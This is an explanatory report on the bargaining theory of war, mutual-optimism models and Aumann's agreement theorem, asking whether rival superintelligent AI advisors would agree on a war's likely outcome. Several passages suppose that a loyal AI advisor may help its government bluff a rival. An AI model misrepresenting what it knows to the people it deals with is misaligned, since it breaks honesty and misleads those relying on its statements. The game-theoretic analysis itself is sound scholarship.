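# Whether rival superintelligent advisors would agree on the likely outcome of a war

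## War as a failed bargain, and the case that AI advisors would prevent it

In international relations, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failure to strike a deal. Two governments want the same thing, usually territory or influence, and either could fight for it. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division ought to suit both better than war. Governments sometimes fail to agree on one, and the theory's explanations include disagreement about who would win. A government that expects victory will turn down an offer that its rival thinks generous, and if both expect victory, there may be no offer that both would take.

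Advanced AI might remove this cause of war. Suppose each government had an advisor, meaning an AI system that makes forecasts and recommendations for that government and is loyal to it. Suppose also that both advisors were superintelligent (more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) and equally capable. Some writers on AI expect that two such advisors would reach the same estimate of who would win a war and what each side would lose, and that their governments could then settle any remaining dispute by treaty with smaller losses than by war. Even if the advisors agreed, their shared estimate could be wrong.

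### The bargaining range

The standard statement of the theory is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are costly yet keep happening, and Fearon asked how they could break out between governments whose leaders weigh the costs and act for the country as a whole. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he thought the second group very important in practice.

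People often say that wars happen because no world government exists to stop them, or because both sides expect the gains to outweigh the losses. Neither answer explains why the two sides don't make a deal instead. After a war, both could see that they would have been better off agreeing to the same settlement at the start, without the deaths and destruction. Both know this before the war too, at least in outline, so an explanation of war has to show what stops them from reaching a deal.

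A small model makes the point exact. Let D be a state that wants to change the present division of something valuable, and S a state that is content with it. Set the value of the whole thing at 1, and let x be the share that goes to D, so that S keeps 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything. D wins with probability p, its win probability, and S wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs D an amount c_D and costs S an amount c_S, both as shares of the value of the thing in dispute. On average, then, war is worth this much to each side:

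- to D: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_D = p − c_D
- to S: (1 − p) − c_S

D does better with a peaceful share x than with a war if x > p − c_D. S does better if 1 − x > 1 − p − c_S, or x < p + c_S. Both sides therefore prefer any division inside the bargaining range, [p − c_D, p + c_S], to fighting. The width of this range is c_D + c_S, which doesn't depend on the win probability p. A stronger D can insist on a larger share because the whole range shifts upward, but the range exists however lopsided the contest is, as long as fighting has some cost.

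In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 if they agree on how. If they don't, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In the model's terms, p is 0.5, both costs are 0.2, and the bargaining range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

In the model, a side's cost of war, c, is measured relative to how much it values the prize. A government that cares intensely about a province therefore has a low c even if it expects heavy casualties. The model represents resolve, the willingness to bear costs for what is at stake, as a low c.

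Fearon needs three assumptions for the result. First, there is a true probability that D would win, and both sides know this even if they don't know its value. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling, so they like getting half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like. The third looks the weakest, but governments can add money to a deal or trade concessions on other matters, as when Russia sold Alaska to the United States. Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts and so avoided wars among families. The dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War was harder to settle this way. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but no public would have stood for it. Fearon attributes such cases mostly to domestic politics and gives them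 little weight as an explanation of war.

### Why the range can go unused

If a suitable deal nearly always exists, governments that go to war must have failed either to find it or to trust it. Fearon gives one main explanation for each failure.

Failure to trust is a commitment problem. Both sides may know which deals are available and still fight because neither can bind itself to keep one. His clearest case is a rising power. If D will be much stronger in a few years, it will reopen today's bargain then, and no court can stop it. S may prefer to fight now, while its odds are better, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if D never attacked. The essay *ai takeoff and nuclear war* applies the same reasoning to AI. A government whose rival is about to finish a superweapon might do better to offer something in return for a promise never to use the weapon than to attack,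 but it has little reason to do so without some strong way of enforcing the promise. Better forecasts would not solve this problem, because it can arise even when the two sides agree about who would win. In the rising-power case, their agreement about the odds now and later is part of what gives S a reason to fight. Commitment problems would therefore remain even if the advisors agreed completely, so they are separate from the question of whether the advisors would agree.

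Forecasts might solve the problem of rivals failing to find the deal. If each player in the $100 example is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both players that much. This is mutual optimism, in which each side rates its own chances of winning higher than the other side does. The optimism gap measures it as the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances, minus 1. When both sides are certain of winning, the gap is 1, its maximum. Smaller gaps still shrink the bargaining range but don't always close it.

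The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 comes close to the model. Russian leaders thought their forces would almost certainly beat Japan's. At the council that decided for war, the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to nearly 1.5. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, but the Russians, confident of their strength, made no real concessions. Japan's intelligence service had given its commanders a clear picture of Russian weaknesses, and the Japanese also knew far better than outsiders how much their own army had improved in the previous decade. Most European observers agreed with the Russians about the likely outcome, but Japan won.

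Fearon considers three possible reasons why governments hold estimates like these. Leaders may believe patriotic talk about their soldiers' courage. Analysts who have the same facts may reach different conclusions about weapons and tactics because the world is complicated. Or each side may have private information, meaning facts relevant to the war that only it knows. Fearon counts only private information as a cause of disagreement between fully rational parties, and he classes differences that arise from complexity as bounded rationality, the limits on what a mind can work out. A superintelligent advisor need not share its government's patriotic fervour, and it should cope with complexity far better than a general staff does. If Fearon's list were complete, private information would be the only remaining reason for two such advisors to disagree.

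But secrets alone do not explain a war, because two governments that know different things could share what they know, agree on an estimate and avoid the losses of a war. Fearon argues that each also has a motive to misrepresent what it knows. A government wants peace, but it also wants a good deal, and it can get a better one by looking stronger or more determined than it is. Suppose S can announce what it would fight for before D makes its demand, and a false announcement carries no penalty. Whatever its real readiness to fight, S does best to say whatever draws the smallest demand, so D learns nothing from the announcement. Japan had a second reason for silence in 1904, since explaining how it planned to win might have helped the Russians prevent it.

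A government is easier to believe when it takes risks to show its resolve. Mobilizing troops is a risk that a less determined government would avoid, so it is evidence of resolve, but it also makes war more likely.

### Probability and evidence

All of this assumes that the outcome of a single war has a probability. Because the war would happen at most once, "D has a 70 percent chance of winning" expresses a forecaster's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a frequency. Two forecasters can hold different degrees of belief about the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake.

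Forecasters change these beliefs in response to evidence, which is called updating. The probability a forecaster assigns before considering a piece of evidence is its prior, and the probability it assigns afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the change. Suppose an advisor's prior is 0.5 that D would win, and a report arrives that D's army has managed a difficult river crossing in an exercise. The advisor estimates that an army good enough to win would manage this 60 percent of the time, and an army bound to lose only 20 percent of the time. It multiplies the prior probability of each outcome by the probability of the crossing given that outcome, getting 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for a win and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a loss. The posterior probability of a win is 0.30 divided by the total of 0.40, or 0.75.

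Another advisor, with a prior of 0.2, reads the same report in the same way and reaches a posterior of 0.12 / 0.28, or about 0.43. Both advisors updated correctly and moved toward D, but their estimates are still far apart. Different priors are enough to cause this disagreement, as are different evidence and different judgments of what the evidence shows.

Fearon rules out different priors by adopting a principle from the economist John Harsanyi, that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. Game theorists call this the common prior assumption. Fearon notes that such agents cannot "agree to disagree", meaning they cannot hold different probabilities for an event while it is common knowledge between them that they do. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved this in 1976. The optimistic view of AI advisors relies heavily on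 this theorem, or on the intuition behind it.

### The optimistic claim and a first reply

The optimistic view took shape largely in online forums about AI and rationality. In a June 2017 discussion of how AI systems might cooperate, one contributor wrote that "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war" and would instead agree about the likely outcome and trade resources in that proportion. War wastes resources, the contributor reasoned, so two agents fight only if they have different beliefs about how the war would go, and then at least one of them has a belief that is wrong and harmful to itself. Other participants raised Fearon's objection about secrets. The contributor answered that an agent with a hidden advantage could reveal it to a rival that had bound itself beforehand to concede more if the advantage turned out to be real, or the two could simulate the war and accept the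 result as binding. On this view, the AIs would eventually agree on every question of fact and disagree only about what they value.

Another contributor, writing about a fictional civilization whose people find war baffling, thought that the intelligence needed to stop fighting might not be far above the human average.

These arguments are about AI systems that control resources and might fight each other. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, has a related hope for systems that advise human decision makers. He compares governments and companies that may have reason to sabotage one another's AI projects to Cold War rivals, whose deterrence was stable only to the extent that each side understood the game. He expects trusted AI advisors to ensure that all the decision makers know "the state of play" and the implications of their moves. This would be hard for an advisor loyal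 to one side, because it would know its own government's secrets but have to guess at the other's.

The 2017 argument also depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Its author set the standard for rationality close to the mathematical ideal and included the ability to make binding promises, so agents who meet that standard have no commitment problem by definition. The author conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard and that almost nothing is known about it.

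Aumann's theorem concerns agents that treat every observation as evidence and update the probability of every possible hypothesis. No person does this, and a reply in another forum discussion argues that no superintelligence could either. An agent is simpler than the world it lives in, and the world is far simpler than the full set of possible hypotheses about it, so no agent could hold them all. A real advisor has to select hypotheses and use shortcuts to weigh them. Two advisors that selected different hypotheses could therefore read the same evidence and reach different probabilities. In Fearon's terms, complexity would again be a source of disagreement, this time because of the number of possible hypotheses.

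This seems right, but it leaves open how large the difference would be. Two advisors could both fall well short of the ideal and still put the probability of victory within a few points of each other, especially if they had learned from similar data and simplified the world in similar ways. They would then agree partly because they made the same mistakes. That might be enough to keep the peace. Suppose both advisors in the $100 example put D's chances at 0.9 when the truth was 0.5. D would hold out for a share of at least 0.7, and S would be willing to concede more than that, so they could reach a deal. They would avoid war, but S would give up far more than it needed to.

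The optimistic claim holds only if the advisors' estimates agree closely enough to leave some bargaining range and each government knows that they agree. If S's advisor privately gives D a 60 percent chance of winning while S's diplomats insist on 30, D faces the same cheap-talk problem as the Russians and Japanese did, and a loyal advisor may well help its government bluff. The governments therefore need something close to common knowledge that the estimates agree, which is harder to achieve than the agreement itself.

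Finally, the estimate they share has to cover everything the bargain depends on, including each side's costs and resolve as well as its chance of winning. In one version of Fearon's model, D and S agree exactly on p, but D does not know c_S. D chooses how much to take, and S then gives way or fights. Taking more gains D more if S gives way, but makes S more likely to fight. Unless D's own costs are high, its best choice carries some risk of war. Fearon used this case to argue against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that states that agree on their relative power are very unlikely to fight.

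## How far apart two forecasts must be before a peaceful deal fails

Fearon's bargaining range, from p − c_D to p + c_S, uses one win probability for both governments. Suppose instead that each government relies on its own advisor. Let p_D be D's chance of winning as estimated by D's advisor, and p_S be S's chance of winning as estimated by S's advisor. If the advisors agree, p_D and p_S sum to 1. If they disagree, a deal may still be possible, depending on how large the disagreement is compared with the cost of war.

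### The optimism-gap test

D values war at p_D − c_D, so it will accept any share at least that large. S values war at p_S − c_S and insists on keeping at least that much, so the most it will concede to D is 1 − p_S + c_S. Some division suits both only if D's minimum is no higher than S's maximum:

p_D − c_D ≤ 1 − p_S + c_S

Putting the estimates on one side and the costs on the other gives

p_D + p_S − 1 ≤ c_D + c_S

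A peaceful deal exists when the optimism gap is no larger than the two governments' combined cost of war. When the two are equal, only one division remains, and both sides are indifferent between it and fighting. When the gap is smaller, the width of the bargaining range is the combined cost minus the gap.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, state the same condition in terms of the value of war. No division suits both sides when their expected values of fighting sum to more than the whole prize. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, give both sides the same cost of fighting, c, so no division suits both when their estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 1 + 2c.

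The table applies the test to four pairs of forecasts. Each side's cost of war is 0.08, so the combined cost is 0.16.

| D's estimate of its own chances | S's estimate of its own chances | Optimism gap | Shares for D that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.37 to 0.63 |

In the top row D wants at least 0.57 and S wants to keep at least 0.47, which adds up to 1.04, more than there is to divide. In the next row D wants 0.52 and S wants 0.44, which leaves 0.04 to bargain over, although each side still believes it is more likely to win than to lose. In the bottom row each side thinks the other is more likely to win, so the gap is negative and the bargaining range is 0.26 wide, wider than if the two had agreed. A deal is therefore easier to find when both sides are pessimistic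 than when they agree.

Two forecasts can also rule out a deal when only one side expects to win. If one side puts its own chance of winning at 0.75 and the other puts its own at 0.45, the gap between their forecasts is 0.20, the same as in the top row.

Fearon points out that economists had already explained lawsuits this way. Trials are expensive, so plaintiff and defendant ought to settle, and early studies attributed the cases that reached court to the parties' different expectations of the verdict. For example, a plaintiff might put its chance of winning at 70 percent while the defendant puts it at 40 percent, so their expectations of the award differ by 30 percent of the claim. If each would spend a tenth of the claim on lawyers, settling would save them only 20 percent, and they go to trial.

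Political scientists have also tried to measure the gap between governments' forecasts. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes a method that Bas and Schub used, which starts from each country's score on an index of national capabilities. Each government adds up the scores on its own side, including those of any secret allies, but has to guess at the other side's secret alliances. In theory, the two estimates of victory sum to 1 if there are no secret alliances and to more than 1 if there are. The gap can be small. Suppose two sides look equally strong, but one has a secret ally that adds a fifth to its strength, and each takes its share of total strength as its chance of winning. The side with the ally estimates 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55, and the other estimates 0.5. The gap is a little under 0.05, so combined war costs of 5 percent of the stakes would leave room for a deal.

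### Why governments can miss a deal that exists

Passing the test means only that some division would suit both sides. The governments still have to find it, and one that doesn't know how strong its rival is may prefer to offer less and risk war. Slantchev and Tarar show this in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), using a model in which one side makes a single offer. Fearon's model has the same structure, with unknown costs instead of unknown strength.

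D is unhappy with the present division because it holds less than it could expect from war. S offers D a new share, y, which D can accept, ending the dispute, or refuse, starting a war. If S knew D's chance of winning, p, it would offer exactly p − c_D, the least D would accept, and there would be no war. But D may be strong, winning with probability p_h, or weak, winning with the lower probability p_w. D knows which, while S knows only that D is strong with probability q.

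Let p_h be 0.7, p_w be 0.4, each side's cost be 0.1, and q be 0.5. A strong D accepts nothing below 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and a weak D accepts anything from 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 upwards. S therefore has two sensible offers:

- The high offer, 0.6. D accepts it whether strong or weak, and S keeps 0.4 for certain.
- The low offer, 0.3. A weak D accepts it and S keeps 0.7. A strong D refuses it and S gets a war worth 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2. Since the two cases are equally likely, the offer is worth 0.45 to S on average.

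S does better with the low offer, so war follows whenever D is strong, which is half the time.

The same comparison gives the general rule. By making the low offer, S saves p_h − p_w if D is weak. If D is strong, S loses the surplus that a peaceful deal would have given it, c_D + c_S. The saving has probability 1 − q and the loss has probability q, so the low offer pays when (1 − q)(p_h − p_w) is at least q(c_D + c_S). Solving for q gives Slantchev and Tarar's threshold:

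k = (p_h − p_w) / (p_h − p_w + c_D + c_S)

S makes the low offer when q is at or below k, though at exactly k it is indifferent. Here k is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and q is 0.5, so S makes the low offer.

Yet these forecasts pass the optimism-gap test. S's advisor gives D an average chance of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and so gives S 0.45. A strong D puts its own chances at 0.7. The two estimates sum to 1.15, and the gap of 0.15 is below the combined cost of 0.20. Both sides would therefore prefer any share for D between 0.60 and 0.65 to war. But S would rather offer only 0.3, with an even chance that D accepts and an even chance of war.

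If the two possibilities are closer, with a strong D winning with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. Since q is still 0.5, S makes the high offer, which is now 0.5, and keeps 0.5. The low offer of 0.4 would leave S with 0.6 half the time and a war worth 0.3 the other half, an average of 0.45. D accepts the high offer whether it is strong or weak, so peace is certain.

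S's advisor reports the same average in both versions, a 55 percent chance that D would win, but war breaks out half the time in one version and never in the other. The versions differ in how far D's true strength might lie from the average, so an advisor that gave its government only a single number would leave out the information that determines whether war occurs.

The threshold can also be written in terms of the optimism gap, which is (1 − q)(p_h − p_w) when D is strong. S gambles whenever this gap is at least q times the combined cost, which is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 in the example. The original gap of 0.15 was small enough for a deal to exist but too large for S to offer it. After the narrowing, the gap is 0.05, so S makes the offer. In this model, the advisors therefore have to agree more closely than the optimism-gap test alone requires.

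Moving closer to agreement doesn't lower the risk smoothly, either. With k at 0.6, suppose D is in fact strong and S's advisor gathers evidence that raises q from 0.5 to 0.59. The optimism gap shrinks, but S still makes the low offer and D still refuses it. Once q passes 0.6, S switches to the high offer and the risk of war disappears. Below the threshold, the chance of war is q, the chance that D is strong. Oddly, as Fey and Ramsay point out in their 2016 paper, this means war becomes less likely as S grows more confident that D is weak. This is one of their objections to counting such wars as wars of mutual optimism.

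S may still end up at war even if it can make a second offer after D refuses the first. With only two possible strengths, S would learn from the refusal that D is strong and would want to offer more. Slantchev and Tarar show that with three possible strengths, S may gamble again. Suppose D's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and each side's cost is still 0.1. S does best to begin with 0.15, which only the weakest D accepts. After a refusal, S knows that D is one of the two stronger types, each equally likely. If S could make one final offer, it could offer 0.65 and keep 0.35 for certain, or offer 0.4, which the middle type accepts and the strongest refuses, for an average of 0.375. S would choose 0.4, and would end up fighting the strongest D.

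This result depends partly on who controls the bargaining. Slantchev and Tarar cite Leventoğlu and Tarar's earlier finding that the gamble is the only outcome when one side has all the bargaining power. When the power is shared, several outcomes are possible, and in some S does not take the risk. The model therefore shows that governments can miss an available deal, but not how often they would.

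### When both sides have secrets

In Slantchev and Tarar's model, D knows the true odds. If both governments had secrets, each would be unsure of the other's strength, and the side making the offer would have to consider what it revealed, since a modest demand might look like an admission of weakness. Fey and Ramsay's 2016 paper studies this case with a bargaining game in which each side's strength is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the strengths are t_1 and t_2, side 1 wins with probability 1/2 + (t_1 − t_2)/4, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. War costs each side 0.1.

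Each side knows its own strength and averages over the other's. The optimism gap is (t_1 + t_2 − 1)/4, which exceeds the combined cost of 0.2 only when the two strengths sum to more than 1.8, as they do in 2 percent of possible pairs. Yet Fey and Ramsay find war across a large region of the other pairs, including some whose estimates sum to less than 1. They also find that some pairs whose estimates sum to slightly more than 1 settle peacefully. The extra wars happen because a bold demand is evidence of strength, so a proposer who is somewhat stronger than it might have been gains by demanding more. The strongest recipients refuse such demands. Every proposer except possibly the very weakest therefore accepts some risk of war, however poor its prospects.

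Pessimism also does less to prevent war when governments can't bargain over the terms. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) model two countries that must either accept an equal split or fight. Each country has an equal chance of being type A, B or C. Types A and B beat C with probability 0.65, and every other match is even. With a war cost of 0.1, no type expects to gain from attacking. Even A and B, which have the best odds, expect to win with probability 0.55, so war is worth 0.45 to them and peace is worth 0.5.

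Peace is one stable outcome of this game, but in another, A and B always attack and only C holds back. A's choice matters only if the other country isn't attacking, which means the other is a C, and attacking a C is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. So A attacks, B attacks for the same reason, and war breaks out eight times in nine. Attacking makes sense because each government expects the other to attack unless it is weak, so an advisor's forecast of the rival's behavior matters here as much as its forecast of the war. With the same win probabilities, advisors that both expected restraint could keep their governments at peace.

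### Close relative to what

Two advisors' forecasts can differ and still allow a peaceful deal, as long as the gap between them is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a fraction of the value at stake. Suppose each side expects losses equivalent to $8 billion. In a dispute over something worth $100 billion, c is 0.08 for each side and the largest gap that leaves a deal is 0.16. This limit depends on the value of the prize even when the forecasts stay the same. If the prize is worth only $50 billion, the limit rises to 0.32, and the forecasts in the top row of the table would no longer prevent a settlement. If it is worth $200 billion, the limit falls to 0.08, and even the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.52 leave no deal.

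The lower the expected costs of war, the more closely the advisors' forecasts have to match. The same is true when S has to guess D's strength. Possible win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 led to peace when war cost each side 0.1. If it cost each side only 0.02, k would rise from 1/3 to about 0.71, and S would go back to gambling. A technology that made fighting less destructive could therefore cancel the benefit of better forecasts. An error in the cost estimates could do the same, since an advisor that wrongly expects a short, low-cost campaign shrinks the range of possible deals, just as one that overrates its side's chances does.

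The optimism-gap test doesn't use the true probability of victory, so two governments can still reach a deal when their advisors make the same mistake, and improving only one advisor can rule that deal out. Suppose both advisors put D's chances at 0.8 when the truth is 0.5, and war costs each side 0.1. The gap is zero, and both sides would prefer any share for D between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. S then acquires a better advisor, which correctly puts S's chances at 0.5. D still puts its own chances at 0.8, so the gap rises to 0.3. This exceeds the combined cost of 0.2, so no deal is acceptable to both. If D's advisor also corrects its forecast to 0.5, a deal is possible again, with D's share between 0.4 and 0.6.

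Japan's better knowledge may have made a peaceful deal with Russia harder to reach in 1904. The optimism gap between the two countries was nearly 0.5, so a deal would have been possible only if the combined cost of war to both sides was nearly half the value of the stakes. If Japan's leaders had known less and shared the Russian estimate, the gap would have been close to zero, and both governments would have been better off with a settlement on Russia's terms than with war.

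## Aumann's theorem and what it requires

If two rival advisors always gave the same win probability, the optimism gap between their governments would always be zero. The main theoretical reason to expect such agreement is a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It states that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. The people could be AI advisors, and the event could be a country's victory in a war.

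A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. If one of them announces it to the class, it becomes common knowledge, even though the students learn nothing new about the instructor.

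### Nine possible states

Aumann's model starts from a list of possible states, each a complete description of the situation, including who would win and what each advisor has learned. An advisor's evidence usually doesn't identify the true state, but it narrows it to a group of states called a cell. Each advisor's cells don't overlap and together cover every state, so they form a partition.

Suppose there are two countries, A and B, and nine equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 9. A would win a war in states 3 and 4 and lose in the rest. Advisor 1 learns from its evidence whether the true state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Advisor 2 learns whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Each advisor's forecast of A's chance of winning is the share of states in the set it has learned in which A wins.

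| True state | Advisor 1's cell | Advisor 1's forecast that A wins | Advisor 2's cell | Advisor 2's forecast that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 4 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 5 or 6 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 7 or 8 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 9 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {9} | 0 |

Suppose the true state is 1. Advisor 1 puts A's chances at 1/3 and advisor 2 puts them at 1/2, although they have the same prior and neither has made a mistake. If advisor 2 works for A and advisor 1 works for B, then A rates its own chances at 1/2 and B rates its own at 2/3. The optimism gap is 1/6, so there is no deal both sides would accept unless their combined cost of war is at least that large.

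Each advisor even knows the other's forecast. Advisor 1 thinks the state could be 1, 2 or 3, and in all three advisor 2 would forecast 1/2. Advisor 2 thinks it could be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and in all four advisor 1 would forecast 1/3. But if the state were 4, advisor 1 would think 5 and 6 were possible too, and in those states advisor 2 would forecast 0. Advisor 2 can't rule out state 4, so it can't be sure that advisor 1 knows its forecast. So the forecasts are not common knowledge, and the theorem doesn't apply. Aumann made the same point with four states and forecasts of 1/2 and 1/3.

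The smallest event that is common knowledge in state 1 can be found by starting with the states that advisor 1 can't rule out, {1,2,3}. Adding every state that advisor 2 couldn't rule out if one of those were true gives {1,2,3,4}. Doing the same for advisor 1 gives {1,2,3,4,5,6}, and alternating until the set stops growing gives all nine states. So although both advisors know that the true state is not 9, this is not common knowledge between them.

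### The proof

Call the smallest common-knowledge event K. If it is common knowledge that advisor 1's forecast is q_1, then its forecast must be q_1 in every state in K. K is made up of whole cells of advisor 1's partition. Within each cell, the probability that A wins is q_1 times the probability of the cell, because that is what a forecast of q_1 means. Adding up the cells gives

Pr(A wins and K) = q_1 × Pr(K)

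K is also made up of whole cells of advisor 2's partition, so the same addition gives Pr(A wins and K) = q_2 × Pr(K). The left-hand side is the same for both advisors, so q_1 = q_2. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains the result in terms of averages. A forecast that is the same everywhere in K must equal its average over K, and both advisors' forecasts have the same average over K.

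In the nine-state example, the advisors can disagree because their forecasts are not common knowledge. A wins in two of the nine states, so the average over K is 2/9. Advisor 1 forecasts 1/3, 1/3 and 0 in its three equal cells, and Advisor 2 forecasts 1/2 in four states and 0 in five, so each advisor's forecasts also average 2/9. But both advisors' forecasts vary within K, so they can differ in a particular state.

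Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics was trivial. But the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that as students they could not believe the paper, and neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow.

### What the conditions mean for rival advisors

The two sums in the proof give the same number only because both advisors assign the states the same prior probabilities. If their priors differ, each forecast still equals that advisor's own average over K, but the two averages can differ. The advisors who read the same report of a river crossing, with priors of 0.5 and 0.2, reached forecasts of 0.75 and 0.43. Those forecasts could be common knowledge, and neither advisor would have a reason to change their forecast. Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from Harsanyi, but conceded that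 his theorem might be evidence against it, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities.

The common prior also has to cover what the other advisor might have seen. Aumann imagines two people who watch separate tosses of the same coin, whose bias could be anything. One sees a single head and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees a single tail and puts it at 1/3. If each knows that the other saw one toss, they can exchange forecasts and both move to 1/2. But three heads and a tail would also give a forecast of 2/3. A person who doesn't know how many tosses the other saw may give more weight to their own forecast, and needs a prior on that number to work out how far to move. Rival advisors would need a shared prior on how many spies and sensors each government has, and on how good they are.

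The theorem also assumes exact Bayesian updating, but its conclusion survives some errors. Geanakoplos found that agents still cannot agree to disagree if their errors are "nondeluded", meaning that an agent never rules out the true state, and "balanced", a technical condition on how the sets of states they consider possible fit together. An advisor that updates when an alarm sounds but not when the alarm stays silent makes such an error. Suspected errors are harder to deal with. Aumann suggests that people who respect each other may still disagree because each thinks the other has systematic biases, such as ignoring unpleasant information. B may suspect that A's generals trained their advisor to be optimistic, which can keep the forecasts apart even if B is wrong. Aaronson therefore states the theorem for people who have common knowledge of each other's rationality and honesty.

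The formal theorem concerns only what the advisors believe, but honesty matters because people usually learn each other's beliefs by being told them. Aumann notes that posteriors become common knowledge if two people tell each other theirs "and trust each other". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says it was his fault. She already knew that, and she learns from his apology that he knows it too, but only because she believes he is being honest. A government has no such trust in an advisor that may be helping its rival to bluff.

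An honest announcement is also new evidence, so it can lead the advisors to revise their forecasts. If the advisors in state 1 openly announced 1/3 and 1/2, further exchanges would bring them both to 1/3.

### Agreement without accuracy or pooling

The theorem implies that the two forecasts are equal, but both can be wrong. Each is the average over K under the shared prior. If that prior gives too much weight to states in which tanks easily break through, both advisors will overrate the attacker, and exchanging forecasts will not reveal the mistake.

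The advisors can also agree without having pooled their evidence. Suppose A has chosen one of six sectors to attack, and B has placed its reserves behind one of the six. All combinations are equally likely, and A wins unless it attacks where the reserves are. Each advisor knows only its own government's choice, so both put A's chances at 5/6. They would give the same forecast whatever the choices were, so the forecasts are common knowledge. Yet if the advisors compared the two choices, they would know who would win. This is a military version of a case with two dice in a forum review called *We Can't Disagree Forever*. The governments could still make a deal based on the 5/6, but one of them would get much less than the full facts would have justified.

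The paper under review, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), *We Can't Disagree Forever*, shows that agreement without pooling evidence is rare, because an exact forecast usually reveals the evidence behind it. The review illustrates this with two slightly loaded dice, whose faces come up between 16.4 and 17.0 percent of the time. A player who says a match has a 17.0 percent chance has revealed which number they rolled. If A's sectors differed slightly in the same way, A's exact forecast would reveal where it planned to attack. A government could round the forecast to keep the plan secret, and the advisors could then agree without pooling their evidence.

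Forecasts that match may still change. *Rational Dialogues* gives an example in which two perfectly rational people take turns stating a probability. Each says 1/4 twice, and then both move to 3/4. The first statement reveals nothing, because the first speaker would have said 1/4 in every state. Each of the next three statements rules out states in which the speaker would have said something else, until the first speaker has learned enough to move to 3/4. Governments that signed a treaty as soon as their advisors' numbers matched might soon find that the numbers had changed.

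For some questions, the only forecasts that can be common knowledge are 0 and 1. Lehrer and Samet (2003), in *Agreeing to Agree*, consider two firms that want to agree on the odds that one is more profitable than the other. Suppose, similarly, that the stronger army always wins, that there are finitely many possible strengths and no ties, and that each advisor knows only its own army's strength. In a state where one army has the greatest strength found anywhere in K, its advisor is certain that it would win. If that advisor's forecast is common knowledge, it must be the same in every state in K, so the advisor is certain in all of them. The advisors therefore can't share a commonly known forecast of 0.6, and any forecast they could share would reveal which army was stronger. This argument fails if luck can decide a battle, because even an army known to be stronger might lose.

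### When the advisors are only nearly certain

Governments rarely know anything about each other with certainty, so the theorem would be of little practical use if it failed whenever there was any doubt. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that it weakens gradually. They replaced knowledge with belief to at least some probability. They called this probability p, but this report calls it r because p already stands for the win probability. A claim is common r-belief if both advisors give it a probability of at least r, both give a probability of at least r to both of them doing so, and so on.

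Monderer and Samet proved that if two posteriors are common r-belief, they can't differ by more than 2(1 − r). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, lowered the limit to 1 − r and showed that it can't go any lower. For example, suppose r is 0.9 and there are eleven equally likely cases, one of type a, nine of type b and one of type c. Side A wins in types a and b. Advisor 1 can recognize type c but can't tell a from b, while advisor 2 can recognize type a but can't tell b from c. If the true type is b, advisor 1 is certain that side A would win, and advisor 2 puts its chances at 9/10. Each advisor also gives type b a probability of 9/10, and b is the only type in which the two forecasts are 1 and 0.9. The forecasts are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1, the maximum.

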